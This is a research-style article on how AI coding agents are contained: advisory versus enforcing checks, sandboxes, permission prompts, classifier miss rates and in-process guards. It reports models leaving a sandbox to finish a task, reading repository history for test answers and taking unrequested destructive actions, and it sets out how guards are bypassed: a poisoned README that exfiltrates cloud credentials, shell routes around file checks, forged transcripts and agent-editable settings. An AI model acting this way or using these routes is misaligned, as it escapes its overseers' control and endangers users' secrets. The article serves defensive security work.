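# Runtime enforcement and advisory safety checks for AI agents: sandboxes, system-call interception and authenticated execution

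## What separates a check that advises from one that enforces?

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop. The model proposes each action in a structured request called a tool call. The harness, an ordinary program around the model, carries out the action and returns the result as text, which the model uses to propose its next action. A tool may write a file, search the web, send an e-mail or run a shell command, which is a line of text that starts a program on the computer.

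An agent with such tools can also delete the wrong directory or send a password to a stranger, so developers surround it with checks. They write rules into the model's instructions, train classifiers to recognise dangerous requests, ask the user for permission, or have the operating system limit which files a program may open. A check is advisory if the action can go ahead without the check's result or despite a rejection, and it enforces if the action has to go through the check and the check can block it.

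Computer scientists made this distinction long before language models existed. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a tutorial on controlling access to data on shared computers, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) did not count a mechanism as protection if a user could deliberately bypass it. They acknowledged that such mechanisms prevent accidents and are often essential, but thought it unwise to rely on one where another user might attack systematically.

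### A build to fix and a README

A developer asks a coding agent on her laptop to repair a build (the procedure that turns source code into a program that runs) and then upload a short status report to a service her company has approved. The agent opens the repository's README, which explains how to set up the project. An attacker has added a sentence to the setup steps asking for the user's cloud credentials to be included in the status report. The credentials are in `~/.aws/credentials`, in the developer's home directory and outside the repository, and anyone who has them can act on her cloud account. The attacker's sentence is a prompt injection, which is text that the agent receives as reading material but the model takes as an instruction.

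Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a similar case. In a controlled exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher persuaded an employee by e-mail to paste a prompt into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt looked like routine setup work, but it included an instruction to read the same credentials file, encode its contents and send them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. This result is weak evidence of how often other prompts would succeed, but it is enough to show that a current model's judgement cannot be the only safeguard against sending out the file's contents.

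The laptop example differs from the exercise in two ways. First, the instruction comes from the repository, not the user. Anthropic also reports this route, noting that a connector to the code-hosting site GitHub can pass every malware check and still load a poisoned README into the model's context. Second, the report goes to a destination the company wants the agent to use, so a list of forbidden addresses would not catch it.

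### From the model's text to the file and the network

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) presents the agent's loop as an algorithm. The harness waits for an event, such as a message from the user. It then builds an opening prompt from the session's history, stored memories and descriptions of the available tools, and sends the model a list of messages. It appends the model's answer to the list. If the answer contains a tool call, the harness parses it, runs the tool, appends the result and calls the model again. The loop ends when the task is complete or the harness reaches a step limit.

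In the example, an early tool call reads the README and adds its text to the list that already holds the developer's request. All four agents that Pirch and colleagues examined mix trusted and untrusted text in this way. A first check can be added at this point, such as a scanner for incoming text or a standing instruction like "never disclose credentials". Pirch and colleagues explain that such an instruction affects the machine only through the model, so later text can override it.

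Suppose the model follows the README and writes a small script, `report.py`, that copies the credentials into the report and uploads it. The model then emits a tool call to run `python report.py`. Nothing has left the laptop yet, and the request is still a string in the harness's memory, where a second check, a guard, can examine it. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) describes such guards as monitors that inspect a proposed action and block it, rewrite it or escalate it before it executes. Here the guard receives only `python report.py`, which doesn't mention credentials. It could read the script, but it would then have to work out what the script and any programs it starts will do.

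If the guard allows the call, the harness starts a process, which is a running program with its own memory. By default, the process inherits the developer's access to files, credentials and the network. The harness is not involved again until the process returns its output.

The process cannot access the disk or the network hardware directly. It must send a request, known as a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. `report.py` makes one system call to open the credentials file and others to connect to the reporting service and send data. An ordinary kernel checks whether the developer has permission to read the file and, because she does, opens it. A stricter check can run at the same point. A sandbox limits which files, processes and networks a program can reach. System-call interception pauses individual requests at the kernel boundary so that something outside the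 process can allow, refuse or alter them.

The upload can also be checked at two points further out. An egress proxy, a program outside the sandbox through which all outgoing traffic must pass, can inspect the connection. The reporting service can refuse the upload if the request lacks a valid login. Whatever happens, the script's output goes back into the message list, where the model processes it like any other text.

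The information available to a check depends on its position between the model and the kernel. A guard near the model has access to the conversation, the user's request and the declared purpose of the action, but only a description of the effect. At the kernel, a check can identify the exact file and network address but not why the program is accessing them. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, similarly distinguishes checking calls from confining execution, and concludes that the choice of boundary determines which operations a defence can observe and which effects it can block. *Kairos* (2026), which proposes a monitor on the host's input and output channels, points out that a monitor placed where the harness dispatches tools can detect only the actions that the agent declares.

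### How a verdict comes about, and whether it binds

A check enforces if the action cannot proceed without an approving verdict, and advises if the action can proceed regardless. This distinction is independent of whether the verdict comes from a fixed rule that always gives the same answer, a trained model, or a person. All three kinds of check exist in both enforcing and advisory forms.

| | The action needs the check's consent | The action can go ahead without it |
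|---|---|---|
| **Fixed rule** | The kernel refuses to open the credentials file for any process in the sandbox | A filter rejects commands that contain the file's name, and a script opens the file anyway |
| **Judgement by a model or a person** | The harness drops a tool call that a classifier has flagged or the user has declined | The prompt asks the model to keep credentials private, or a second model logs a warning after the upload |

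*ElephantBroker* (2026) describes an agent runtime that has both kinds of check. On what it calls the advisory path, the runtime includes the model's constraints in the prompt so that the model can plan around them. On the "physical" path, the runtime rejects any tool call whose verdict is "block", so the tool never runs, and the agent receives an error message with the reason. A constraint can have the same wording on both paths, but compliance depends on the model only on the advisory path, because a call rejected on the physical path has no other way to run.

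Checks in the upper right cell of the table mislead people most often, because a rule that gives the same answer every time looks like a guarantee. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) audited three command-line agents and found that they check file paths in some tools but not in others. Even if the file tool applies its rule every time, a write it refuses can still go through the shell.

This case also shows that a check is binding only with respect to a particular effect. The path rule enforces a limit on writes through the file tool but is only advisory for disk writes in general. A classifier that can veto tool calls enforces a limit on those calls, but it enforces protection of the credentials file only if no permitted call can lead to the file. *Stop Means Stop* (2026), which builds a gate for agent frameworks, proves unconditional results about the gate's verdicts, but its claim that the gate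 stops harmful effects holds only if every effect reaches the gate before it gets out. The paper enforces part of that condition by confining the tool process's network traffic, and it lists what still escapes: a write to a shared folder on which another program acts, messages between processes on the same machine, and shared memory.

A binding check can still be wrong. One of the sample policies in *What Can Be Enforced?* forbids an assistant to e-mail personal information to anyone outside an approved list. Checking the recipient takes only a lookup, but deciding whether the message contains personal information takes judgement, which may be mistaken even if no message can leave without it. The paper therefore uses "certified" only for claims that a monitor enforces a policy relative to fixed answers to such questions, or that the risk stays under a bound given explicit statistical assumptions.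 A binding check can also be useless if it blocks too many harmless actions. In a test reported in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026), a small model acting as judge blocked every attack, but also 98.3% of the harmless calls.

Terminology varies across the literature. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), "mediation" means being present and evaluating what happens, while "enforcement" means blocking, altering or rolling back. A recorder that observes every step and stops none would count as mediation without enforcement. The paper makes a good case for mediation because later decisions may depend on earlier events. Opening a credentials file and uploading a report can each be legitimate, but a monitor can treat the upload as suspicious only if it observed the file being opened. Observation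 alone doesn't stop the upload, though, and blocking an action at one point does little if the agent can achieve the same effect at another.

### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) gave the classic test for a check that enforces. The United States Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson's panel had to assume that one of them was malicious, had legitimate access, and could write and run his own programs. A laptop is in a similar position when an agent on it reads text by strangers, then writes and executes scripts.

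The panel's answer was the reference monitor, which compares every reference that a program makes to data, to a device or to another program with a list of what that user may do. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism:

- it must be tamper-proof;
- the system must invoke it every time;
- it must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness one can assure.

Anderson's example of failure was GCOS III, an operating system for a Honeywell computer. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, which made it a reference monitor of a sort. But a program had to call the supervisor to read or write a device, and most of the supervisor ran with the memory check suspended. Anderson held that any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security mechanism, so it must itself be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. The supervisor and its supporting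 software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, and several teams had already broken into the system.

Agent sandboxes have exemptions too. According to Anthropic, a privileged process outside Claude Code's sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, and a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can get that process to run a command unconfined. By Anderson's rule, whatever makes that decision is part of the security apparatus, and that includes the user.

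The tamper-resistance requirement is hard to meet when a check runs alongside the code it checks. In all four agents that Pirch and colleagues studied, the code that controls file access runs with the same privileges as the code that processes untrusted input. Using a second model as a judge avoids this problem, since the judge is outside the agent. But *Ring-0 by Default* points out that the judge's input still includes the text of the action it judges, which an attacker may have written. It is also hard to see how anyone could test a large language model as completely as Anderson wanted.

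A small fixed rule meets these criteria much better. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) claims to meet all three with a rule that runs on every tool call, keeps models out of the decision and depends on a single string. The claim is plausible for tool calls. But `python report.py` is a single tool call, and the rule does not run again when the script opens the credentials file. The mechanism that runs every time a file is opened is in the kernel.

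### Complete mediation and least privilege

Saltzer and Schroeder turned the requirement of constant checking into a design principle, complete mediation. Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, reprints the page of their paper that states it for a university course: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The principle covers start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running, and it calls for scepticism towards any design that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check. A permission dialog with an "always allow" button is such a design. If a developer used it to approve `python report.py` when the script only counted failed tests, her approval still applies after the model rewrites the script.

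Least privilege, from the same list, is the principle that every program and user should have only the rights the job requires. Repairing the build requires the repository, a compiler and perhaps a server from which to download packages, but not the keys to the cloud account. An agent that starts with all the developer's rights violates the principle before it takes any action.

Complete mediation requires a check on every access, and least privilege limits which accesses the check allows. A kernel that checks every file access against the developer's own permissions provides complete mediation, but it still lets an agent read the credentials because the developer is allowed to read them.

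### The confused deputy

That last failure is called the confused deputy problem. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an example from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept its compiler in a directory called SYSX and gave it permission to write files there, so that it could store statistics about its own use. Users of the compiler could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's permission and allowed the write, so the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

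Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's authority rather than to a missing check. The compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's request, and could not indicate which it was using for a given file. He considered having the compiler inspect file names but found no version that worked, because a ban on the billing file would miss other sensitive files and a ban on the whole directory would block people with a right to write there. His remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies an object and authorises its use. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file and receive another from the user for the output. A user with no right to the billing file could not give the compiler a capability for it.

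Hegelich and colleagues apply the story to coding agents. The agent serves two masters, the person who installed it and whatever document or tool description it retrieved last. In the laptop example, the README's author has no right to read the credentials file, but the agent has that right from the developer and uses it on the author's behalf. The kernel cannot distinguish this request from one the developer wanted, since both arrive under the developer's name. Anderson acknowledged that his concept presupposes positive identification of every user at all times. An agent weakens that assumption because the name on a request no longer shows whose idea it was.

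### Careless users, misbehaving models and outside attackers

Anthropic distinguishes three sources of harm, of which the README's author is only one. A user may direct the agent to do damage, either out of malice or by running a command they don't understand. The model may take a harmful action that nobody requested. Anthropic has observed Claude models leaving a sandbox to finish a task and searching a repository's history for the answers to a coding test. An outside attacker may get in through files, tools or the network, using prompt injection or a conventional attack on the software around the model.

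All three can cause the same leak. The developer might paste in a prompt that she has not read closely. The model might find that the upload fails because it has no login, and try the cloud keys on its own initiative. Or the model might follow the instructions in the README.

Advisory checks are most useful against carelessness, which is what Saltzer and Schroeder thought bypassable mechanisms were good for. A dialog that interrupts a user about to delete a directory serves this purpose, even if people come to click through it (Claude Code's users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts). Such checks work less well against a capable model pursuing a goal, which may well find a route that nobody thought to forbid, or against an attacker, who can keep rewording until something passes. Drawing on its February exercise, Anthropic adds that its defences in the model use the user's intent as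 their reference point, so a classifier has nothing unusual to detect when the user types the malicious instruction herself.

An enforcing mechanism works the same way whether a user, a model or a README causes the action. If the credentials never enter the sandbox, no process inside it can send them anywhere. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) argues that a perfectly aligned model can still do something dangerous if nothing around it limits what it can do, and that a successful injection gains the attacker nothing if the execution layer refuses the action. Rashidi also reports that Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking contest with a category for coding agents, made a similar distinction in its rules, which excluded jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) unless the result crossed a security boundary.

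Advisory checks are still necessary, because an enforcing mechanism permits anything within its limits, and useful work often requires wide limits. Suppose the developer next asks the agent to deploy the repaired program to the cloud. The agent now needs the credentials, or at least some way of using them, and it still needs to upload the report. If she makes the credentials file readable inside the sandbox, the sandbox will permit both the reading and the upload. An advisory check is then needed to judge whether the report contains a status update or a set of keys.

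## How often do classifiers, permission prompts and command filters miss?

To tell whether an agent is sending a status update or a set of keys, a harness can ask the developer, ask a second model, or compare the command with a list of forbidden strings. Each check has a miss rate, which is the share of harmful actions it lets through, and a false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless actions it stops. The share of all requests that a check approves is not enough to calculate either rate.

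### Asking the user

Before running a tool call, the harness can show the user the command and wait for them to allow or refuse it. At launch, Claude Code could read files freely but had to ask before writing a file, running a shell command or using the network. Anthropic's August 2026 post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of prompts, compared with the 93% Anthropic reported in May. Neither figure is a miss rate, because most prompts probably concern harmless commands that an attentive user would also approve.

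Anthropic tested how often people refuse dangerous commands in a coding study with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, the classifier that Anthropic offers in place of permission prompts, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Developers protecting their own code may well check prompts more carefully than these testers, who worked in an environment built for the study and had nothing of their own at risk. Anthropic also has an interest in the result because it sells auto mode.

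People did better in a study with clearer prompts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to review every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. Their prompts described each action in plain language, with the recipient or the amount, and an unwanted action came up every few clicks. Both factors together probably explain much of the difference from Anthropic's result. In a second group, a model allowed eight actions by itself and referred the other ten, including all seven unwanted ones, to the participant. Participants in this group approved 46.1% of the unwanted actions.

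Coding agents seldom describe their actions clearly in permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 public reports of agents misusing files and listed user review as a contributing factor in 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched the prompts off. In 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine whatever the script contains.

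Frequent prompts also lead people to disable them. Anthropic found in June 2026 that 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, often for a whole interpreter such as `python`. A quarter of interactive sessions start with all permission checks bypassed. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites older research in which people paid less attention to browser warnings after repeated exposure. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) concludes that referring more actions to a human can make a guard less safe, because each question uses attention that a later one may need.

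### Asking a second model

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model acts as a classifier that can block the agent's tool calls, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run without review, and so do edits inside the project, which the user can inspect through version control. Most other calls go to the classifier, including shell commands, unless one of the user's narrow rules already allows them. The first pass gives a one-word yes-or-no answer, under an instruction to block when in doubt. If it blocks the call, a second pass reasons through the same material before deciding.

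The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the agent's commentary because it could persuade the classifier to approve the action, and tool outputs because they could contain injected text. In the README example, the classifier would not receive the attacker's sentence, but it would receive the developer's request for a status report, the tool call that wrote `report.py`, and the command to run it. Its instructions are to judge the script along with the command, so it has far more information than the string `python report.py` provides. A separate probe scans tool outputs for injected instructions, but it only adds a warning to the agent's context.

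Anthropic measured the classifier on three sets of actions:

| | False alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by employees | Misses on 52 real overeager actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First pass alone** | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| **Both passes** | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one that the agent takes to help the user but that goes beyond what the user authorised. The second pass makes the product usable by cutting interruptions from about 850 to 40 per 10,000 harmless calls, but it more than doubles the misses. Anthropic's statement in May that auto mode catches about 83% of overeager behaviour is based on the 17% miss rate. That rate comes from about nine misses in a sample of 52, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, because it includes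 only those that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the dangerous action but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised it. For example, a user says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to shared code), and the agent force-pushes, overwriting the history on the server. The classifier identifies the force-push but treats the user's remark as permission for it. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits.

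Ambiguous requests should be especially hard for such a classifier, and an independent test supports this. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 prompts for server-administration tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the action's target, scope or risk was not. Across 253 actions that changed something, auto mode missed 81.0% of those it should have stopped. That rate includes harmful actions that never reached the classifier. Ji and colleagues wrote the prompts to be difficult, so the 81.0% doesn't estimate the miss rate for ordinary work, nor does the 17% estimate it for vague requests.

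Ji and colleagues ran their test in spring 2026, before Anthropic strengthened the classifier with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety testing company. Apollo tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the repository and its surroundings, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never received. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

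OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs commands in a sandbox, and a model reviews its requests to go beyond the sandbox, for example to write outside the permitted directories. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an internal snapshot of 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. On synthetic tests, it caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of injection cases meant to run code, steal secrets or upload data. The paper uses synthetic cases because OpenAI's own traffic contains too few dangerous ones.

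According to *Auto-review*, OpenAI's documentation for the feature, a harmful action that the sandbox permits never reaches this reviewer. The reviewer receives tool outputs, which Anthropic withholds from its classifier. These outputs can help it establish where an address or a file name came from, but they also expose it to anything an attacker has written in them. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues don't expect systems of this kind to provide deterministic guarantees.

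### Lists of forbidden commands

A command filter compares the text of a proposed command with a list of strings or patterns and blocks the command if it matches. It takes almost no compute to run, and the developer can read it. But it checks only the wording, and a shell command can be written in many ways that have the same effect. Rashidi reports that researchers collected 1,709 such lists from GitHub and found between 69.0% and 98.6% of them fragile, depending on the class of bypass. These are percentages of lists rather than commands, so they can't be compared with the classifiers' miss rates. A filter that an attacker can bypass may still stop an agent from wiping a directory by mistake.

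Lists of permitted commands have a related weakness, since one broad entry can allow almost anything. Anthropic's auto mode suspends user rules that allow a whole interpreter, because a rule allowing every `python` command would keep the classifier from examining the scripts that could do the most damage. Anthropic concedes that its list of rules to suspend is bound to be incomplete.

### Prompt injection and the pasted prompt

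Attackers, unlike overeager agents, try to deceive checks. Anthropic cites a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. In it, injections against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on about 0.1% of single attempts. After 100 attempts, with the attacker adapting to earlier results, the success rate was 5–6%. These figures measure the model's own resistance.

Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each in July 2026. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three newer Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence of the classifier's effect, because attacks on the same models without it succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, is a better test of what a reviewer adds. Attacks succeeded in 19.03% of attempts with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, so Auto-review failed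 to stop about three in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, used its own browser tools in place of the vendors', and tested a version of Auto-review that OpenAI has since replaced.

All these injections were in material the agent read while working, but in the February phishing exercise the attacker's text arrived as the user's own message. A classifier like auto mode's treats the user's messages as the record of what the user has authorised, so sending out the credentials matched the request. Withholding tool outputs from the classifier doesn't help, because the attack isn't in them. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

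By August Anthropic had added "hard denies" to auto mode, a category that includes sending code or secrets to an external party. The classifier is supposed to refuse such an action even if the user requests it, so she has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. The classifier still has to judge what counts as sending secrets out, which is harder when, as in the README example, the destination is a service that her company has approved.

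### From one action to ten

A miss rate applies to a single risky action, and a long task may contain several. If a check misses a share *m* of risky actions, and each miss is independent of the others, the probability that at least one of *n* risky actions gets through is

1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ.

With *m* = 0.17 and *n* = 10, the probability of at least one miss is 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or about 84%. With the 7% miss rate that auto mode had against Apollo's attacks, it is about 52%. To keep the probability below 1% over ten risky actions, the miss rate would have to be about 0.1%. However, *n* counts only risky actions, and many sessions contain none.

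The 84% figure assumes that misses are independent, which is probably false. If they cluster, 84% is too high. A classifier that treats "clean up the PR" as permission for one force-push will probably accept the next one too. In the extreme case, ten identical actions all get the same verdict, so the probability of at least one miss stays at 17%, but a miss lets all ten through. The Gray Swan figures may show some clustering. A success rate of 0.1% per attempt would give 9.5% after 100 independent attempts, but the reported rate is 5–6%, even though the attacker was adapting. Rounding could also explain the difference, since a true rate of 0.06% per attempt would give about 6%.

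A refusal can make an agent's later attempts more likely to succeed than its first. Claude Code and Codex tell the agent why an action was refused so that it can look for a safer route, but an agent set on its goal, or an attacker, can use the same information to find a route that passes. Both products limit repeated attempts. Codex aborts the agent's turn after three denials in a row or ten among the last 50 reviews, while Claude Code's auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. When approving commands manually, though, the testers in Anthropic's study refused fewer dangerous ones as their sessions went on.

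If two reviewers tend to miss the same actions, adding the second helps less than multiplying their miss rates would suggest. Anthropic's counts allow a rough test of this. Auto mode let through 116 of the 1,053 planted commands. The testers refused only 6 of those (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 that auto mode blocked (15%). Having them review the commands auto mode allowed would have reduced the misses only from 116 to 110.

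### Can a rule replace judgement?

Ng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, argue that safety instilled in training is "structurally insufficient" for agents that run code, change files and send messages. Training rewards a model according to a statistical stand-in for human preferences, and the model may learn to satisfy the stand-in instead. Training also covers a finite set of examples, while a deployed agent meets unanticipated inputs. A list of permitted tools works the same way on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Ng and colleagues therefore propose that the harness block dangerous actions before they run and require evidence afterwards, such as a fresh run of the tests before it accepts that a bug is fixed. Evidence collected afterwards can't undo a credential leak, and they acknowledge that preventing a destructive side effect requires a check before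 the action runs.

Ng and colleagues' main evidence on prevention is a survey of 52 incidents between March 2016 and January 2026. They judged that a working harness would have fully prevented 40 and partly mitigated 11, and they attributed only one mainly to the model's internal goals. These are judgements about what would have happened, and the survey can't include harm that training averted, which leaves no incident to record. More importantly, the harness layers they credit include output filters, permission gates and monitors as well as sandboxes. Many of these layers depend on a classifier or a tired user, and would have missed some of the 40 incidents.

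The same difficulty affects their example of a formal rule, a system that requires human approval for shell commands. The requirement to ask is a fixed rule, but a person decides whether to approve, and in Anthropic's study people approved the dangerous command about six times out of seven.

The reply to Ng and colleagues is that some harmful actions break no rule that anyone could sensibly have written. In one of Anthropic's internal incidents, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and it prepared to delete branches on the shared server, though she may have meant only her local copies. She had the right to delete both and might have wanted to on another day, so only the meaning of her request distinguishes a deletion she wanted from one she didn't. Anthropic tried a classifier that received the tool calls without the user's messages. It missed less than any other version but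 blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Rashidi cites a study in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1%, and found that none of the access-control papers in his survey addressed the problem.

Ng and colleagues concede part of this. They assign properties that depend on meaning to classifiers, within narrow domains, and say that an action that can't safely be repeated should go to a human if the task has no checkable standard. The reply doesn't refute their case against relying on training alone, because judgement can be necessary and still be unreliable. The two sides still disagree about who should decide the cases that rules leave open. The evidence so far is against sending them all to a person, because people do worse as the number of questions grows. The evidence against asking a person rarely and in plain language is weaker, and nobody has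 yet tested that approach on developers with their own systems at stake. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

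## Why does a check fail when the agent's code runs in the same trusted runtime?

Some program has to apply the decision on a tool call, whether a user, a classifier or a fixed rule makes it. Usually that program is the harness, and the guard is a function inside it. The guard can restrain the model, because the model produces only text and can't change the guard's code or the list of rules in the harness's memory. Other code in the harness may be able to change them. The harness is a trusted runtime, meaning that the system's security depends on the code running there behaving correctly.

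### What code in the same process can reach

An operating system normally stops one process from writing into another's memory, but it doesn't protect pieces of code within the same process from each other. The harness, its libraries, the guard and any plugin (an add-on that the harness loads) therefore share memory and have the same rights to files and the network.

Code in that process can therefore bypass a guard without exploiting a flaw in its rules. It can change the data the guard reads, for instance by adding a command to the list of permitted ones. It can remove the hook, which is the point in the harness's code that calls the guard. It can also leave the guard intact and call the tool directly or open the file itself, because the guard checks only the requests that the harness passes to it. The guard is therefore only advisory for code that is already running, even though it enforces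 a limit on the model's proposals.

Some harnesses turn the model's text into code that runs in the trusted runtime. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Letta, a server for agents with long-term memory, runs tools in its own process without isolation by default. The developers of smolagents, a framework for building agents, warn that its built-in Python executor is not a security sandbox. If a harness runs model-written Python in the guard's own process, that code can do things the model could not do by proposing a tool call.

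In the README example, `python report.py` starts a separate process, so the script can't directly overwrite the guard's variables. But an unconfined script can still edit any of the developer's files that the guard will read later.

A guard can also be protected without a separate process. OpenFang, another agent runtime that Zou and colleagues examined, can run modules as WebAssembly, a format in which each module has its own memory and can call only the functions that the host program provides. Such a module therefore cannot access a guard in the same process, provided that the WebAssembly runtime has no exploitable flaw.

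### OpenClaw's plugins

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that users host themselves. Its gateway, a long-running program, connects chat services such as WhatsApp and Slack to a model and its tools. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the gateway a key trust boundary because it controls who can reach the agent and which session each message enters.

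According to OpenClaw's *Plugin internals*, the gateway loads native plugins into its own process, where they can register tools, hooks, chat channels and model providers. The plugin documentation in openskynet, a fork of the project, says that plugins run without a sandbox and that a loaded plugin has the same process-level trust as the core code. GitLab's *GHSA-ff98-w8hj-qrxf*, a security advisory from March 2026, covers a function through which plugins can run system commands. It describes the issue as a clarification of the trust boundary, because OpenClaw treats plugins as trusted code.

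Before a plugin runs, OpenClaw reads its manifest, a file describing the plugin and its settings, and can validate the configuration without executing the plugin's code. The user can refuse the plugin at this point. After the plugin loads, no check inside the gateway can reliably restrict it. A skill made up only of written instructions is different, because its text goes to the model, and a guard can still examine any tool call the model then proposes.

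clawpatrol, a gateway with its own plugin system, takes the opposite default and runs plugins in a sandbox. A plugin that needs full access to the host, for instance to read the user's cloud configuration, must declare this, and the gateway keeps it closed until the operator approves. The operator can still make a bad decision, but has to make it for that plugin explicitly.

### Governance toolkits that run as libraries

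Companies that deploy agents can also buy or download policy engines. Microsoft (2026) offers one in its Agent Governance Toolkit and invites developers to think of it as "the kernel for AI agents". The engine checks each action against written rules before the action runs, and Microsoft reports that this takes under 0.1 milliseconds in 99% of cases.

Zou and colleagues object to the comparison with a kernel. The core engine is a library that the developer imports into the agent's own process, so any code with access to the interpreter could alter the policy, skip the evaluation or call a tool directly. Microsoft's documentation describes the toolkit as application-level governance rather than isolation by the operating-system kernel. *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, a guide to the product, notes that the documentation recommends separate containers for agents that need such isolation.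 The guide also reports 992 conformance tests. Such tests can show that the engine returns the right verdict on the calls it receives, but they provide little evidence about calls that bypass it.

Other systems that use operating-system terms have the same weakness. AIOS, a scheduler for agents, runs some of them as threads inside its own server, where they can bypass what it calls its system-call layer. SmythOS attaches access rules to the functions through which agents reach storage and other services, but code that obtains the underlying object bypasses those rules.

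Zou and colleagues propose a security kernel outside the agent, which the agent can use only through three adapters, for models, tools and storage. They acknowledge that the whole argument depends on the agent having no other route, and they leave whoever deploys the system to ensure this. An agent has another route if it keeps a cloud key in its environment or can open files directly.

The AgentKernel paper also says the guarantee would survive if a developer embedded AgentKernel in the application as a library. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's criticism of Microsoft's engine, since an embedded library would share the agent's memory too. The design also relies on two language-model classifiers inside the trusted part, and the researchers have yet to test its performance and security under realistic workloads. For these reasons, the paper's argument against in-process governance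 is stronger than its argument for AgentKernel as the replacement.

### Transcripts and settings that the agent can rewrite

A guard in a separate process is still vulnerable if it takes its rules or facts from files that the agent can change. *Ring-0 by Default* demonstrates this with the transcripts that Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI save so that users can resume a session later. All three agents loaded a forged record in the transcript as a message from the user. The experiment tested whether the agents verify their records, not how often an attacker would succeed in forging one.

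A forged user message could mislead the model, and a classifier such as auto mode's might also treat it as permission. To insert one, `report.py` would need write access to the transcript. It would have that access if it ran unsandboxed under the developer's account, but not if a sandbox allowed writes only to the repository and the transcripts were stored elsewhere.

All three agents also accepted a time supplied by a tool. A rule that ends a permission after an hour would be of little use if the agent's own tools supplied the time.

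Settings files are even more sensitive because they may contain the rules themselves. Coding agents need write access to the repository, and projects often keep their agent settings there. If those settings can permit commands or define hooks, an agent that edits them can change the checks on its next session. Anthropic warns of a similar problem with memory files, workspaces and the stored state of long-running agents, where an injection reloads whenever the agent starts. Keeping the policy in a file that only a more privileged account can write prevents the agent from editing it, but the harness must also ignore any weaker policy in the project.

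### Checks that come into force too late

Claude Code displays the prompt "Do you trust this folder?" when a user opens an unfamiliar project. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three vulnerabilities that let code run before the user answered.

In the most direct case, a developer clones a repository to review a proposed change. An attacker has defined a hook in the repository's `.claude/settings.json` file, here a command that Claude Code runs automatically at a set point. Claude Code read the project's settings during start-up, before it displayed the question, so the attacker's command ran regardless of the developer's answer. The model played no part in this, so even perfect judgement on its part would have made no difference, and there was no tool call for a guard to examine.

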